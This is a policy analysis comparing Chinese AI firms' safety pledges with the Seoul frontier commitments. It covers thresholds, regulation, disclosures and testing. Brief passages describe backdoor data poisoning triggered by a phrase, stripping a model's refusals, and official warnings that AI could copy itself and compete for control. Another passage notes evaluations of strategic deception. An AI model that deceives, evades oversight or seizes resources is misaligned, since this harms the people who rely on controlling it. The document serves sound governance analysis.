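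The stop commitment makes no exception for cases where a competitor has already released something more dangerous. Anthropic or OpenAI could argue that each company defines its own thresholds, and that nothing forbids defining them relative to existing risk. The wording may allow this, but most people in May 2024 did not understand the promise to mean a threshold that rises whenever a competitor is careless.

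Western and non-Western signatories have both fallen short, but in different ways. Anthropic weakened its promise to stop, but that does not excuse Zhipu for breaking its promise to publish. Anyone can compare Anthropic's old and new policies and object to the change. Zhipu has never said publicly what would make it stop, so critics have less to compare its conduct against.

The two failures may also reinforce each other. If American companies relax their safeguards when competitors lack comparable ones, every missing framework gives them another excuse. The institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. The index does not cover Microsoft and G42, the remaining two of the six, so it provides no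 evidence on whether they have loosened their safeguards.

### Does home law explain the gap?

Western companies now have legal reasons to write these documents. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework on their websites and follow it. They must review it every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million, according to Zhang and colleagues. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027.

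Companies must comply with the EU's AI Act, and they can show that they do by signing the voluntary code of practice or in some other way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to demand information or recall models began a year later. The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models on the EU market, according to the same site.

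These rules came too late to explain why Western companies first published their frameworks. METR's list from early 2025 already included eleven of the twelve frameworks, one of them an xAI draft. The EU finished its code that July, and California's governor signed the bill in September. Some companies may have written their frameworks early because they expected regulation, but either the Seoul deadline mattered more or the companies wanted frameworks anyway.

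Law explains a good deal of what happened afterwards. Anthropic now has a compliance framework alongside its voluntary policy. The framework covers the EU code's four risk areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The voluntary policy leaves out cyberattacks and manipulation. The framework also uses California's measure of a catastrophe, more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A company can weaken its promise to pause even as its legal paperwork gets longer, because the Californian statute requires it to describe its thresholds and safeguards but not to promise to stop.

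Mistral, which is based in Paris, signed the EU code but has no public framework. Companies have to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, as a speaker explained in *The EU Code of Practice*, but that is different from publishing them, so Mistral may have submitted one that outsiders have not seen. It may also think its models fall outside the safety chapter. IBM also signed the code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but has still published only its summary. California's law binds only large developers, so it may not apply to Inflection.

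G42, Canada's Cohere and South Korea's Naver all published frameworks without either law behind them, so a home law cannot be necessary. The lack of one is plausibly part of the reason for the Chinese companies' record, because their regulators ask for registration and security assessments rather than a public framework. But the AI Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. Zhipu has taken no public position on the code. If it produced a framework after a request from Brussels, that would be good evidence that a lack of legal pressure had kept it from publishing one earlier.

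### Staff and intent

A shortage of safety staff is a weaker explanation. Zhipu told the institute that its Safety Center has more than ten technical employees, who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting round a model's refusals. The team is small compared with the several safety teams at Anthropic or OpenAI, and its members may know little about biological weapons. But ten people could manage a first version of a framework, because METR publishes examples, including one for developers that are not yet at the frontier, and offers to help companies write their own.

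xAI shows how little staff a company needs to publish something. The reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and it has a framework with numerical thresholds. They also found that nothing in it connects crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment. Staff probably matter more for whether a framework is any good than for whether it exists. IBM and Samsung are much too large to plead poverty. The explanation might hold for Inflection or 01.AI, but neither has said how many people work on safety.

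The remaining explanation is lack of intent, which is hard to test. If the only evidence that a company doesn't care is its missing framework, the explanation is circular. For Mistral there is independent evidence. The reviewers found that its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them, so lack of intent fits Mistral better than law or staff does.

This explanation fits Zhipu only in part. The company is not indifferent, since its chief executive signs statements about extreme risk and it answered a long survey that xAI and Mistral ignored. Its leaders probably have some concern but see no one who would reward them for publishing or punish them for not publishing. The American leaders were concerned too, but they still loosened their promises once competition made keeping them a disadvantage. There are no survey answers from TII, MiniMax or 01.AI, so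 outsiders cannot tell whether they lack the people or the interest.

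## What did Chinese industry promise in its own commitments?

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese companies that have not yet delivered the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, also signed a safety pledge in China. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) issued the pledge in December 2024, with seventeen companies as the first signatories. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the alliance, and its think tank, CAICT, runs the alliance's secretariat. Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the alliance.

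The Chinese commitments are voluntary, like the Seoul ones, but the people behind them are much closer to those who write China's rules. In 2019 and 2020, as Singer notes, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and drafted an industry pledge on self-discipline. That work later became the basis for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 could therefore expect parts of the text to become law one day, which gave it reason both to take the promises seriously and to keep them mild.

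### The seventeen companies

An English reader can easily miss who signed. The list in China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) gives registered company names, some of them in literal translation. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Xiyu". Under their usual names, the signatories are:

| Type of company | Signatories |
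|---|---|
| Large internet and hardware groups | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine), Huawei, Tencent |
| Language-model start-ups | 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| Older AI and software companies | 360, 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime |
| State-owned telecoms operators | China Mobile, China Telecom (through its AI subsidiary) |

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek signed the AIIA's commitments but not the Seoul pledge. Moonshot is the most obvious absence. ByteDance signed through a subsidiary that sells cloud services, so it is less clear how much of the company is bound.

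The group is also much more varied than the one at Seoul. Megvii became known for facial recognition and China Mobile runs a phone network, so a promise about the most advanced language models would have had little relevance to either company. The drafters needed a text that such companies could sign alongside DeepSeek.

### The six commitments beside the Seoul text

The comparison has to cover both the eight numbered paragraphs of the Seoul text and the list of good practices that comes before them.

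| Chinese commitment | What the companies promise | Closest Seoul promise | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Safety teams | Appoint a leader and a team for AI safety, set "realistic" risk baselines, manage risk throughout development and deployment | Paragraph VI on roles and resources; paragraph I on assessing risk across a model's life | No intolerable-risk thresholds and no promise to stop; adds measures for open-source releases |
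| II. Testing | Red-team models before releasing or updating them | Red-teaming "for severe and novel threats"; paragraph I | Tests focus on reliability in fields such as medicine and law |
| III. Data security | Catch poisoned training data, encrypt operational data, control who can see it | None | Added |
| IV. Infrastructure security | Monitor hardware and software, run penetration tests, prepare for incidents | Cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights | Adds incident response; does not mention weights |
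| V. Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, uses, limits and risks | Public reporting of the same things; paragraph VII | No safety framework and no deadline |
| VI. Frontier research | Study risks in new applications, share the findings, build AI that helps society | Research on societal risks; AI for the world's greatest challenges | Names bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" |

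The Chinese commitments overlap most with the list of good practices in the Seoul commitments. At Seoul, companies affirmed that they would report "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The Chinese companies promised clear information on a model's "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both groups also promised, in very similar words, to use AI on society's biggest problems. The Chinese text has fewer close matches with the eight paragraphs of the Seoul commitments, and none with paragraph II, on thresholds, or with the promise at the end of paragraph IV not to develop or deploy a model.

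Red-teaming is the clearest example of the two texts using the same term for different purposes. The Seoul signatories look for severe threats, and the ministers at the same summit gave help with biological weapons as an example. The Chinese signatories test a large model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and how it performs in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A medical model that recommends the wrong dose would fail the Chinese signatories' tests, but one that gives excellent advice might pass even if it could also help someone grow a dangerous virus. A Chinese company could choose to test for that ability too, but Commitment II does not require it.

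### What the Chinese companies added

Commitment III covers data security, which has no counterpart at Seoul. It addresses data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted examples in a model's training data so that the finished model misbehaves. The attacker could make the model behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, which is a serious risk in a model that millions of people download. The rest of the commitment is ordinary data protection. In the 2025 Chinese edition, it says that models must not leak trade secrets, private information or the files that users upload. The English version of this promise, to "prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models", is broader and looks like a promise about harmful answers.

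Commitment I has only one clause on **open-source measures**, a subject the Seoul text left out. Companies promise to take "appropriate" safety measures when they release a model openly. Singer links the clause to the strength of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek in open models. The clause does not require a company to test a copy of the model with its refusals removed, and it does not describe a model that would be too dangerous to release. A developer could meet it with a usage policy and a content filter. Still, a critic could cite the clause in asking DeepSeek or Alibaba what measures they took before a given release. The Seoul text gives critics no similar basis for questioning even the companies that signed it.

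**Incident response** is the third addition. The companies promise emergency procedures, clear responsibilities, and improvements afterwards. These promises apply to attacks on the infrastructure that runs AI systems, so they would help after a break-in at a data centre but not necessarily after a model itself caused harm.

The Chinese commitments also have a wider scope than the Seoul promises, which apply only to frontier models. The Chinese text covers AI models in general and singles out large models for extra testing, so Zhipu could not excuse itself from red-teaming under it on the grounds that an American model was better.

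### What they left out

Chinese signatories do not have to state what level of risk they would refuse to accept, promise to withhold a model, or publish a safety framework by any date. Commitment V calls for disclosure, but companies may provide it in model documentation or a service agreement, so a few paragraphs in the terms of use could be enough.

The Chinese commitments also omit some smaller Seoul promises. The companies did not promise to involve outside testers, reward outsiders who report flaws, or help users recognise AI-generated sound and pictures. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that China has required conspicuous labels on synthetic content since it introduced its deepfake rules. That requirement may have made the last promise unnecessary, but China had no comparable rule on thresholds for catastrophic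 risk.

### Why a baseline is not a threshold

The Chinese companies came closest to a threshold in Commitment I, where they promised to set "realistic" risk baselines. The Chinese text of the 2025 edition describes baselines that "fit actual needs", which sounds more like a standard for everyday operations than a limit on what a company may build. Security engineers, in China as elsewhere, use "baseline" to mean the minimum protection a system should have.

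A Seoul threshold sets a maximum level of risk, and the company has to hold back a model that stays above it. The baseline in the Chinese text may instead be a minimum level of safeguards, with no specific consequence for falling short.

Suppose a developer sets a baseline requiring its model to refuse at least 95 out of 100 forbidden requests. (These numbers are invented.) The model refuses 91, so the engineers train it further. The company keeps its promise by releasing the model only after it refuses 97.

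Suppose the same model can break into 12 of 20 well-defended test networks once someone has trained its refusals away. A Seoul signatory with a threshold of 10 would have to reduce that ability or withhold the model. The Chinese signatory might never have run the test, since its baseline measured refusals. If it did, Commitment I would require it to have a process for dealing with the risk, but that process could consist of a warning in the documentation.

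The difference is smaller in practice than on paper. A strict Chinese company could choose a baseline for dangerous abilities and refuse to release anything that exceeded it, while a lax Seoul signatory could set its threshold at 19 networks out of 20. But the Seoul signatory would have to publish and defend its threshold, whereas Chinese companies have no duty to publish their baselines.

### Was Seoul the model?

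Singer argues that the similar promises, and in places identical wording, give good reason to believe that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. This fits a pattern he sees in Chinese policy, in which a domestic project framed in the Communist Party's own vocabulary comes before an international one.

CAICT's other work from the same month supports Singer to some extent. In the foreword to its *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on governing AI risk, the think tank opened with President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and only then wrote that it had drawn widely on international action and on the efforts of other economies. This is the order Singer describes. The AIIA could also easily have learned about the Seoul text, since Zhipu had signed it seven months earlier and the organisers had approached other Chinese companies.

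One problem with the argument from wording is that Singer makes the two pledges look more alike than they are. Singer writes that under both, companies would use red-teaming to find severe threats, but the red-teaming clause in the Chinese text does not mention severe threats.

The other problem is that the closest matches come from Seoul's list of good practices, which was not new. Seven American companies had made almost the same promises at the White House in July 2023, including one to build AI that would help with "society's greatest challenges". The Chinese drafters could have borrowed from there, or from the many corporate policies that repeat such phrases. The thresholds and the promise to stop were new at Seoul, and the Chinese pledge has no equivalent of either. Seoul probably prompted the Chinese pledge, given the timing and the shared form of an industry promise, but the shared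 phrases are weaker evidence for that than Singer suggests.

He suggests that the red lines may be missing because China wants to use AI for economic growth. This is plausible, but the mix of signatories may be a simpler explanation. It's hard to write a threshold for catastrophic risk that seventeen companies will accept when several of them don't build models anywhere near it. Both explanations could be true, but a later text for advanced developers alone might have included thresholds if the mix of companies was the obstacle, and would not have if the obstacle was economic.

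### CnAISDA

The later text came from a different body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. According to Singer and colleagues, it is mainly a way for existing institutions to speak for China abroad. These institutions include Tsinghua University, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute began with a yearly budget of £50 million and grew to more than a hundred staff. CnAISDA does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who both signed the Beijing statement on red lines in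 March 2024.

It is unclear how close CnAISDA is to the government. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who publicly champions it, wrote that it had government support but didn't name a ministry. Singer and colleagues thought the sponsor might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body. The head of one of the commission's centres spoke at CnAISDA's session in Shanghai the following month, which fits their guess but doesn't confirm it.

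The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) concluded in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the association has leading experts but faces obstacles in turning its ambitions into influence.

CnAISDA's members were willing to discuss red lines. A document from the Paris launch called for scientists and governments to agree on risks and red lines, and for the world to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. The English version also proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version called for early warning about such systems but did not mention thresholds, so the English version sounded closer to the Seoul commitments.

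### The 2025 Framework

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yu Xiaohui led the release of an expanded version of the commitments, with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research centre under the industry ministry. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and David Patterson, all winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, attended the session. The full title, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), can be confusing because a safety framework in the Seoul sense is one company's account of its own thresholds and safeguards. The 2025 Framework is a single text for the whole industry, so Zhipu could not submit it as the document it owes under the Seoul commitments.

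It is also less clear who is making the promises in the 2025 version. The companies signed the 2024 text, but the "members" of CnAISDA, mostly universities and research institutes, launched the new one. CAICT said it would work with "the signatory companies" to carry out the new version, but did not list them in its announcement. The seventeen companies may have accepted the additions, or CAICT may have assumed that their earlier signatures still applied.

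Commitments I to V are almost unchanged. A "database" became a "knowledge base", "security" moved in front of "safety" in several places, and the infrastructure tests now simulate "risk scenarios" instead of "risks". (Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the change of order matters only in English.) The realistic baseline is still there. The drafters left Commitment I as it was, although by July 2025 the Seoul text had been public for fourteen months and at least eleven of its signatories had published frameworks that the drafters could consult.

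Most of the changes are in the last two commitments:

| | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| VI: risks to study | Bias, discrimination or "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and embodied intelligence | Abuse of AI systems in frontier fields |
| VI: action | Assess risks and share research findings | Assess risks, share findings and prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios |
| VII: international cooperation | None | Join global discussions, share experience of managing risk, teach AI skills and help narrow the global divide in access to AI |

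The misuse clause moves closer to the concerns of Seoul by adding a duty to prevent harm, where the earlier version asked mainly for research. Its "high-risk scenarios" could naturally include biological weapons or attacks on power grids, but the drafters named no such scenario. "Frontier" also has a different meaning here. At Seoul it described the most capable models, while the Chinese phrase, *qianyan lingyu*, means frontier fields, which could be advanced areas of science or industry. When CAICT announced the text, it described the addition as guarding against the risks of frontier AI, which is closer to the Seoul meaning than the clause itself.

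The 2025 Framework's other change to Commitment VI, by contrast, removed the companies' 2024 promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines). That promise was the only place where they came close to addressing the danger of losing control of AI. The 2025 Chinese text does not mention agents, robots or anything uncontrollable either, so the omission is not a translation error. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025), published on the technology site IT Home four days after the launch, reproduces the same Chinese wording, so the gap is not an error in one copy.

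Between 2024 and 2025, the Chinese commitments moved towards one of the ministers' two examples at Seoul, help with weapons, and away from the other, AI that evades human oversight. The change came at a session attended by Hinton, Bengio and Yao, who have all warned about AI evading human oversight.

CAICT described what it had added but did not mention the deletion, so the reason can only be guessed. The drafters may have thought that risk management "throughout the entire AI development and deployment life cycle", in Commitment I, already covered agents. They may have wanted to avoid casting doubt on products that Chinese companies were about to sell in large numbers. Or someone may have shortened a paragraph that had become too long. The original clause was weak, because it asked companies only to assess these risks. But in 2024 it gave critics a specific promise to cite if a company ignored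 the control of its agents, and under the newer text they would have to rely on general language.

Commitment VII fills one of the gaps left in 2024. The Seoul signatories had affirmed that they would work towards sharing information, and the Chinese text now includes sharing experience of how to identify, assess and reduce risks. The rest of the commitment covers public education, skills training and fairer access to AI, which have little to do with severe risks. These are closer to the separate business pledge that companies made at Seoul, which no Chinese company joined.

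The opening paragraph also differs between the two languages. In the English version, commitments to self-discipline are a foundation for winning "the trust of the international community", while in the Chinese version they are the key to winning the trust of society, with no mention of foreigners. A Chinese employee and a foreign diplomat could therefore form different ideas of who the promises are for.

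### Has there been a newer version?

No revision of the commitments appears to have followed by late 2026. In January, CAICT published a study of AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). In the foreword, the think tank argued that AI risks take more varied forms than traditional network and data security risks, that defences are still exploratory, and that testing has become harder. It concluded that industry urgently needs a comprehensive, systematic framework for action.

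That was six months after the 2025 Framework came out. CAICT evidently thought seven paragraphs of commitments were not enough, and the study's subtitle describes it as a framework for putting safety governance into practice. If CAICT wanted to make the baseline in Commitment I something outsiders could check, guidance like this would be a natural place to do it. It could specify tests and levels for advanced models without asking China Mobile and Megvii to agree to them.

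## Have Chinese companies carried out their own commitments?

Chinese companies say they have started to carry out their commitments, but no independent party appears to have checked this. In July 2025, seven months after the AIIA issued its pledge, eighteen companies disclosed how they were carrying out its six commitments. CAICT counted 43 practices in these disclosures and reported the figures in its January 2026 blue book. By then, twenty-two companies had signed the pledge, up from seventeen.

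Companies responded to the domestic exercise more quickly than Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have to the Seoul commitments. Those three still have not delivered the frameworks they promised in Seoul. The domestic exercise also required much less. A company could take part by describing its safety team, whereas a Seoul framework must include the conditions under which the company would hold back a model.

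### What the companies disclosed

According to CAICT, the disclosures covered safety team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. If each company had described one practice for each commitment, there would have been 108 entries. CAICT published 43, so the average company described two or three practices, unless CAICT published only a selection.

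CAICT did not name the eighteen companies in the blue book. It did describe what several signatories do, though without saying whether the examples came from the disclosures:

- China Mobile issued an internal guide to AI security risks, which covers its infrastructure, the AI services it provides and the ways people use them.
- iFlytek audits the code of its model-training platform and tries to break into it, looking for faults such as access without permission.
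- Tencent built a tool that scans for weaknesses in thirty kinds of software used to run AI models.

These measures are useful and fit the promises on risk management and infrastructure. An attacker who gets into a training platform could steal a model or tamper with it. But a bank would do most of the same things to protect its computers, and none of the three examples concerns what a model could help someone do or whether it might evade control.

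CAICT's blue book goes further than the pledge by advising developers to set "risk criteria" for frontier risks. These criteria determine how much risk a company will accept, and therefore what it can build and sell. They are close to a Seoul threshold and much more demanding than the "realistic" baseline in Commitment I. CAICT's example is OpenAI, which it describes as sorting risks into four levels and deploying only models rated medium or below. For ordinary red lines, it cites Alibaba, whose rules cover personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. CAICT would have had good reason to cite a Chinese company if one had disclosed a criterion like OpenAI's.

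### Who checked the disclosures

CAICT drafted the pledge through the AIIA and reported on the results, so it would not have been fully independent even if it had tested every claim. It also thanked four signatories, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, for helping with the blue book.

When CAICT announced CnAISDA's 2025 Framework in July 2025, it planned to implement the framework through disclosure and testing. Six months later, it still described such testing as future work, meant partly to verify companies' disclosures.

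CAICT already has some of the tools. The AIIA worked with more than thirty organisations to set up an AI Safety Benchmark with over a million test items and more than twenty attack methods. Its three main headings are red lines, data security and social ethics. "Red lines" seems to mean forbidden content, because CAICT calls the first heading "content safety" elsewhere in the blue book. A 2025 revision has five headings, including "frontier".

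The blue book also reviews testing around the world. CAICT cites its own benchmark as an example of content testing, but for testing against dangerous capability thresholds it cites METR and the Frontier Model Forum, which four American companies founded. So in January 2026 China's main industry tester was still citing foreign examples of the kind of test the Seoul commitments call for, although it had examined code-writing models for cyber risks two months earlier.

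Outsiders could test an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation. If a signatory said that its coding model refuses to write attack code, CAICT could download the weights and run its more than 15,000 coding tests, which cover nine programming languages and thirteen methods of attack. It could then train the model to stop refusing, run the tests again and publish both results. Claims about staff and emergency procedures would be harder to verify because someone would have to visit the company.

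CAICT reasonably attributes the slow progress to the industry's lack of agreement on how to test. Institutions use different methods and data, which makes their results hard to compare. But a company's claim about its own model can still be checked with a single test.

The problem remained in November 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, called for coordinated verification so that outsiders could check safety commitments, compare them and follow them over time. Contributors included people from CAICT and staff of nine of the original seventeen signatories or their corporate groups. The report does not represent the contributors' official positions, but companies whose staff contributed would find it hard to object to the idea publicly.

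The Future of Life Institute's index is the closest thing to an outside assessment, but its reviewers used their own indicators rather than the Chinese pledge. A company could therefore get an F while keeping every promise it made to the AIIA.

### Was DeepSeek missing from the second round?

Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments, the 2025 Framework. If true, this would be worrying, because DeepSeek had become China's best-known AI developer since signing the first pledge and might have been backing away from it.

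A reader disputed this in a comment below the article. The reader said companies had not yet signed the 2025 text because it was only a plan for the AIIA's next steps. The reader also said that DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed that July how they were carrying out the first pledge, and linked to CAICT's disclosure site.

CAICT's documents mostly support the view that companies did not sign the 2025 Framework. The announcement of the Framework named no companies, and CAICT's blue book gave the number of signatories for the 2024 pledge but not for the Framework. If no companies signed the Framework, DeepSeek did not differ from Alibaba or Tencent in this respect.

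The new version's drafters call it a code of conduct, and most of it comes from the pledge that companies had already signed, so the reader was wrong to call it a mere work plan. CAICT's mention of "the signatory companies" could easily have suggested that they had signed the new version. Elmgren and colleagues may also have known something about the Shanghai event that CAICT did not publish.

The claim that DeepSeek disclosed its practices is harder to verify, because the blue book does not name the eighteen companies that did. It is likely true, though DeepSeek could be one of the few original signatories that did not disclose. Twenty-two companies had signed by January 2026, at most five of them after the original seventeen. If all eighteen companies that disclosed were signatories, at least thirteen of the original seventeen must have been among them.

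On this evidence, DeepSeek's supposed absence is not a sign that it had withdrawn. Elmgren and colleagues argue more convincingly in the same passage that the real test of Chinese companies' concern is whether they comply. A disclosure by DeepSeek would help show whether it complies only if someone compared the disclosure with what the company does.

### The argument that pledges become law

A promise that nobody checks may still matter if the government later makes it compulsory. Singer argues that this happened with the AIIA's work of 2019 and 2020. The rules that drew on that work, which cover recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, took effect in 2022 and 2023.

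The argument makes sense, because officials can use a pledge to find out what companies will accept before writing a rule, and companies that adapt early have less to change when the rule takes effect. On the earlier timetable, parts of the December 2024 pledge would become law in about 2027, so it is too early to call the prediction wrong.

But two successes do not show how often such pledges lead to rules. The AIIA has produced many other texts, and the argument would be much weaker if most of them led to no rules. Regulators also had their own reasons to worry about algorithms and deepfakes, and might have written similar rules without any pledge.

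The record since December 2024 gives the argument little support so far. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list four areas in which China has developed specific rules for AI:

| Subject | Issued | Status | Related promise in the 2024 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services, including model registration | July 2023 | Binding | Testing before release, though the rules came first |
| Labels on AI-generated content | March 2025 | Binding | None |
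| AI services that imitate people | April 2026 | Binding | None |
| AI agents | May 2026 | Policy guidance | Research on risks in agents |

The two sets of binding rules that followed the pledge cover subjects it left out. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that the rules on human-like services ban virtual partners and family members for minors. Regulators dropped some requirements from the final version that industry would have found hard to meet at scale. This shows that companies influence Chinese rules, but not that they do so through pledges.

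China also revised its Cybersecurity Law in 2025 and added a clause on AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The pledge's promises on data and infrastructure would naturally fall under that law, but companies were already protecting data and networks before they signed.

The evidence on AI agents supports Singer's argument better. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that thirteen Chinese companies had signed separate AIIA commitments on agent safety before an agent called OpenClaw became popular. As it spread, WeChat users forwarded a warning more than 100,000 times. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing OpenClaw safely, and the AIIA collected good practices from cloud providers and ran security tests.

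The industry pledge came first and official guidance followed, as Singer would expect, but public alarm about OpenClaw could explain the guidance just as well. The agent pledge may help explain why the 2025 Framework no longer mentions agents, since the AIIA could cover them separately in the pledge.

Technical standards are a more direct way to make a pledge enforceable. CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk. It sets requirements for organisation, procedures and risk control, the same three subjects as Commitment I. A standard is often voluntary at first, but a regulator or a large customer can require a company to follow it.

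Ten of the seventeen signatories have already helped write such national standards, which took effect on 1 November 2025, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). The same article describes sample safety questions that a body involved in the drafting helped create. They test whether a model knows that calling for human rights can threaten state power, and that democratisation in Taiwan is "undermining national unity". A company could do very well on these questions without learning whether its model can help with a weapon. If the pledge's "baseline" becomes a standard of this kind, Chinese law will incorporate the pledge but still not cover the risks discussed at Seoul.

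### Severe risks in official Chinese texts

Chinese officials do write about severe risks, mainly in documents that do not bind companies. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 first issued in 2024. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. (It is an official guide to AI risks, separate from CnAISDA's 2025 Framework.)

According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), version 2.0 includes a warning that extremists could use AI to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, because training data may include basic knowledge of these weapons and some systems can look up more. It also states that a sudden leap in which AI copies itself, acquires outside resources and competes with people for control cannot be ruled out. Under a new principle, developers should prevent loss of control, and an appendix requires that humans keep ultimate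 control.

That covers both of the ministers' examples from Seoul, and describes loss of control more vividly than most Western companies' frameworks do. Seven weeks earlier, CnAISDA had released a set of commitments that left out the old promise about "uncontrollable elements". So the omission probably does not reflect an official ban on the subject.

Version 2.0 also has five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. TC260 was still seeking experts to help write a standard for grading AI applications. A company would need a standard like that, with tests, to tell which level its own model had reached.

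Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) stress that the framework is not binding but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. This prediction carries more weight than a similar one about the AIIA's pledge because the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, guided the work and can write the rules itself. It has not hurried to do so, though. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the regulator preferred to exert influence through yearly updates of the framework.

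It has continued the updates. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered version 3.0 in September 2026, and earlier that month reported that the regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology. President Xi also mentioned loss of control of AI at the World AI Conference in July 2026, apparently for the first time, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The same discussion cautions that his speech does not show that China's leaders share the international safety community's worries about models with the wrong goals.

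None of this yet requires a developer to measure whether its model could help make a weapon, or to hold the model back if it could. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues were still asking regulators to make frontier safety policies compulsory. Legal scholars have drafted AI laws, which Concordia AI covered in October, but these are proposals.

Binding law in China therefore covers everyday harms more thoroughly than severe ones. Regulators could add a test for biological or cyber risks to the registration process without a new law. They may already ask some companies for such results in private, but the public, in China or abroad, cannot know whether they do.

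### The Shanghai framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, with its yellow and red lines, is the closest Chinese counterpart to what the Seoul commitments asked for. The two organisations also tested various Chinese and foreign models against it, according to Elmgren and colleagues. Chinese institutions had previously done little work on strategic deception, AI that carries out research and development by itself, or the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The laboratory ran its evaluations with Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the risks and methods closely resembled those in American and British tests.

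If a British tester and a Chinese one use the same software but get different results for the same open-weight model, they can compare their questions and settings to find out why. CAICT says the Chinese industry lacks this kind of comparison.

Testing has continued on Concordia AI's platform for monitoring frontier risks. Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 on 19 July 2026 and reported in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

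After such a result, a developer that had adopted a framework of this kind would have to explain what protection it had added, or why it thought the test was wrong. But no signatory of the AIIA's pledge is known to have adopted the Shanghai framework. The laboratory and Concordia can publish a warning about another organisation's model, but they cannot make its developer act.

They are also not entirely independent of each other's conclusions, since Concordia helped write the framework and promotes AI safety in China. A company that disliked a result could object, but it would then have to offer a better test. That would be progress, because the public has very few results from Chinese developers.

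### What companies have done since

Zhipu has come closest to acting as if it had a threshold. In August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, which had found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company delayed publishing the weights, citing safety as a reason. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly done this before. Reuters first reported his remark, and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* repeated it.

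Zhipu also trained the model to refuse malicious requests and offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs. These are sensible steps for a developer that plans to give everyone a powerful hacking tool. The delay gives software makers time to fix their products, but it does not make the model less capable. According to Axios, Zhipu admitted that it could not control how people modify GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

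The decision fits the clause in Commitment I on taking appropriate measures for open-source releases, and it is the best example so far of a signatory following that clause. It may have hurt Zhipu's business, since the company loses money and needs developers to use its models. Zhipu has not published which test results would justify a delay or which would call for more than a delay, so outsiders cannot tell whether it will treat the next model the same way.

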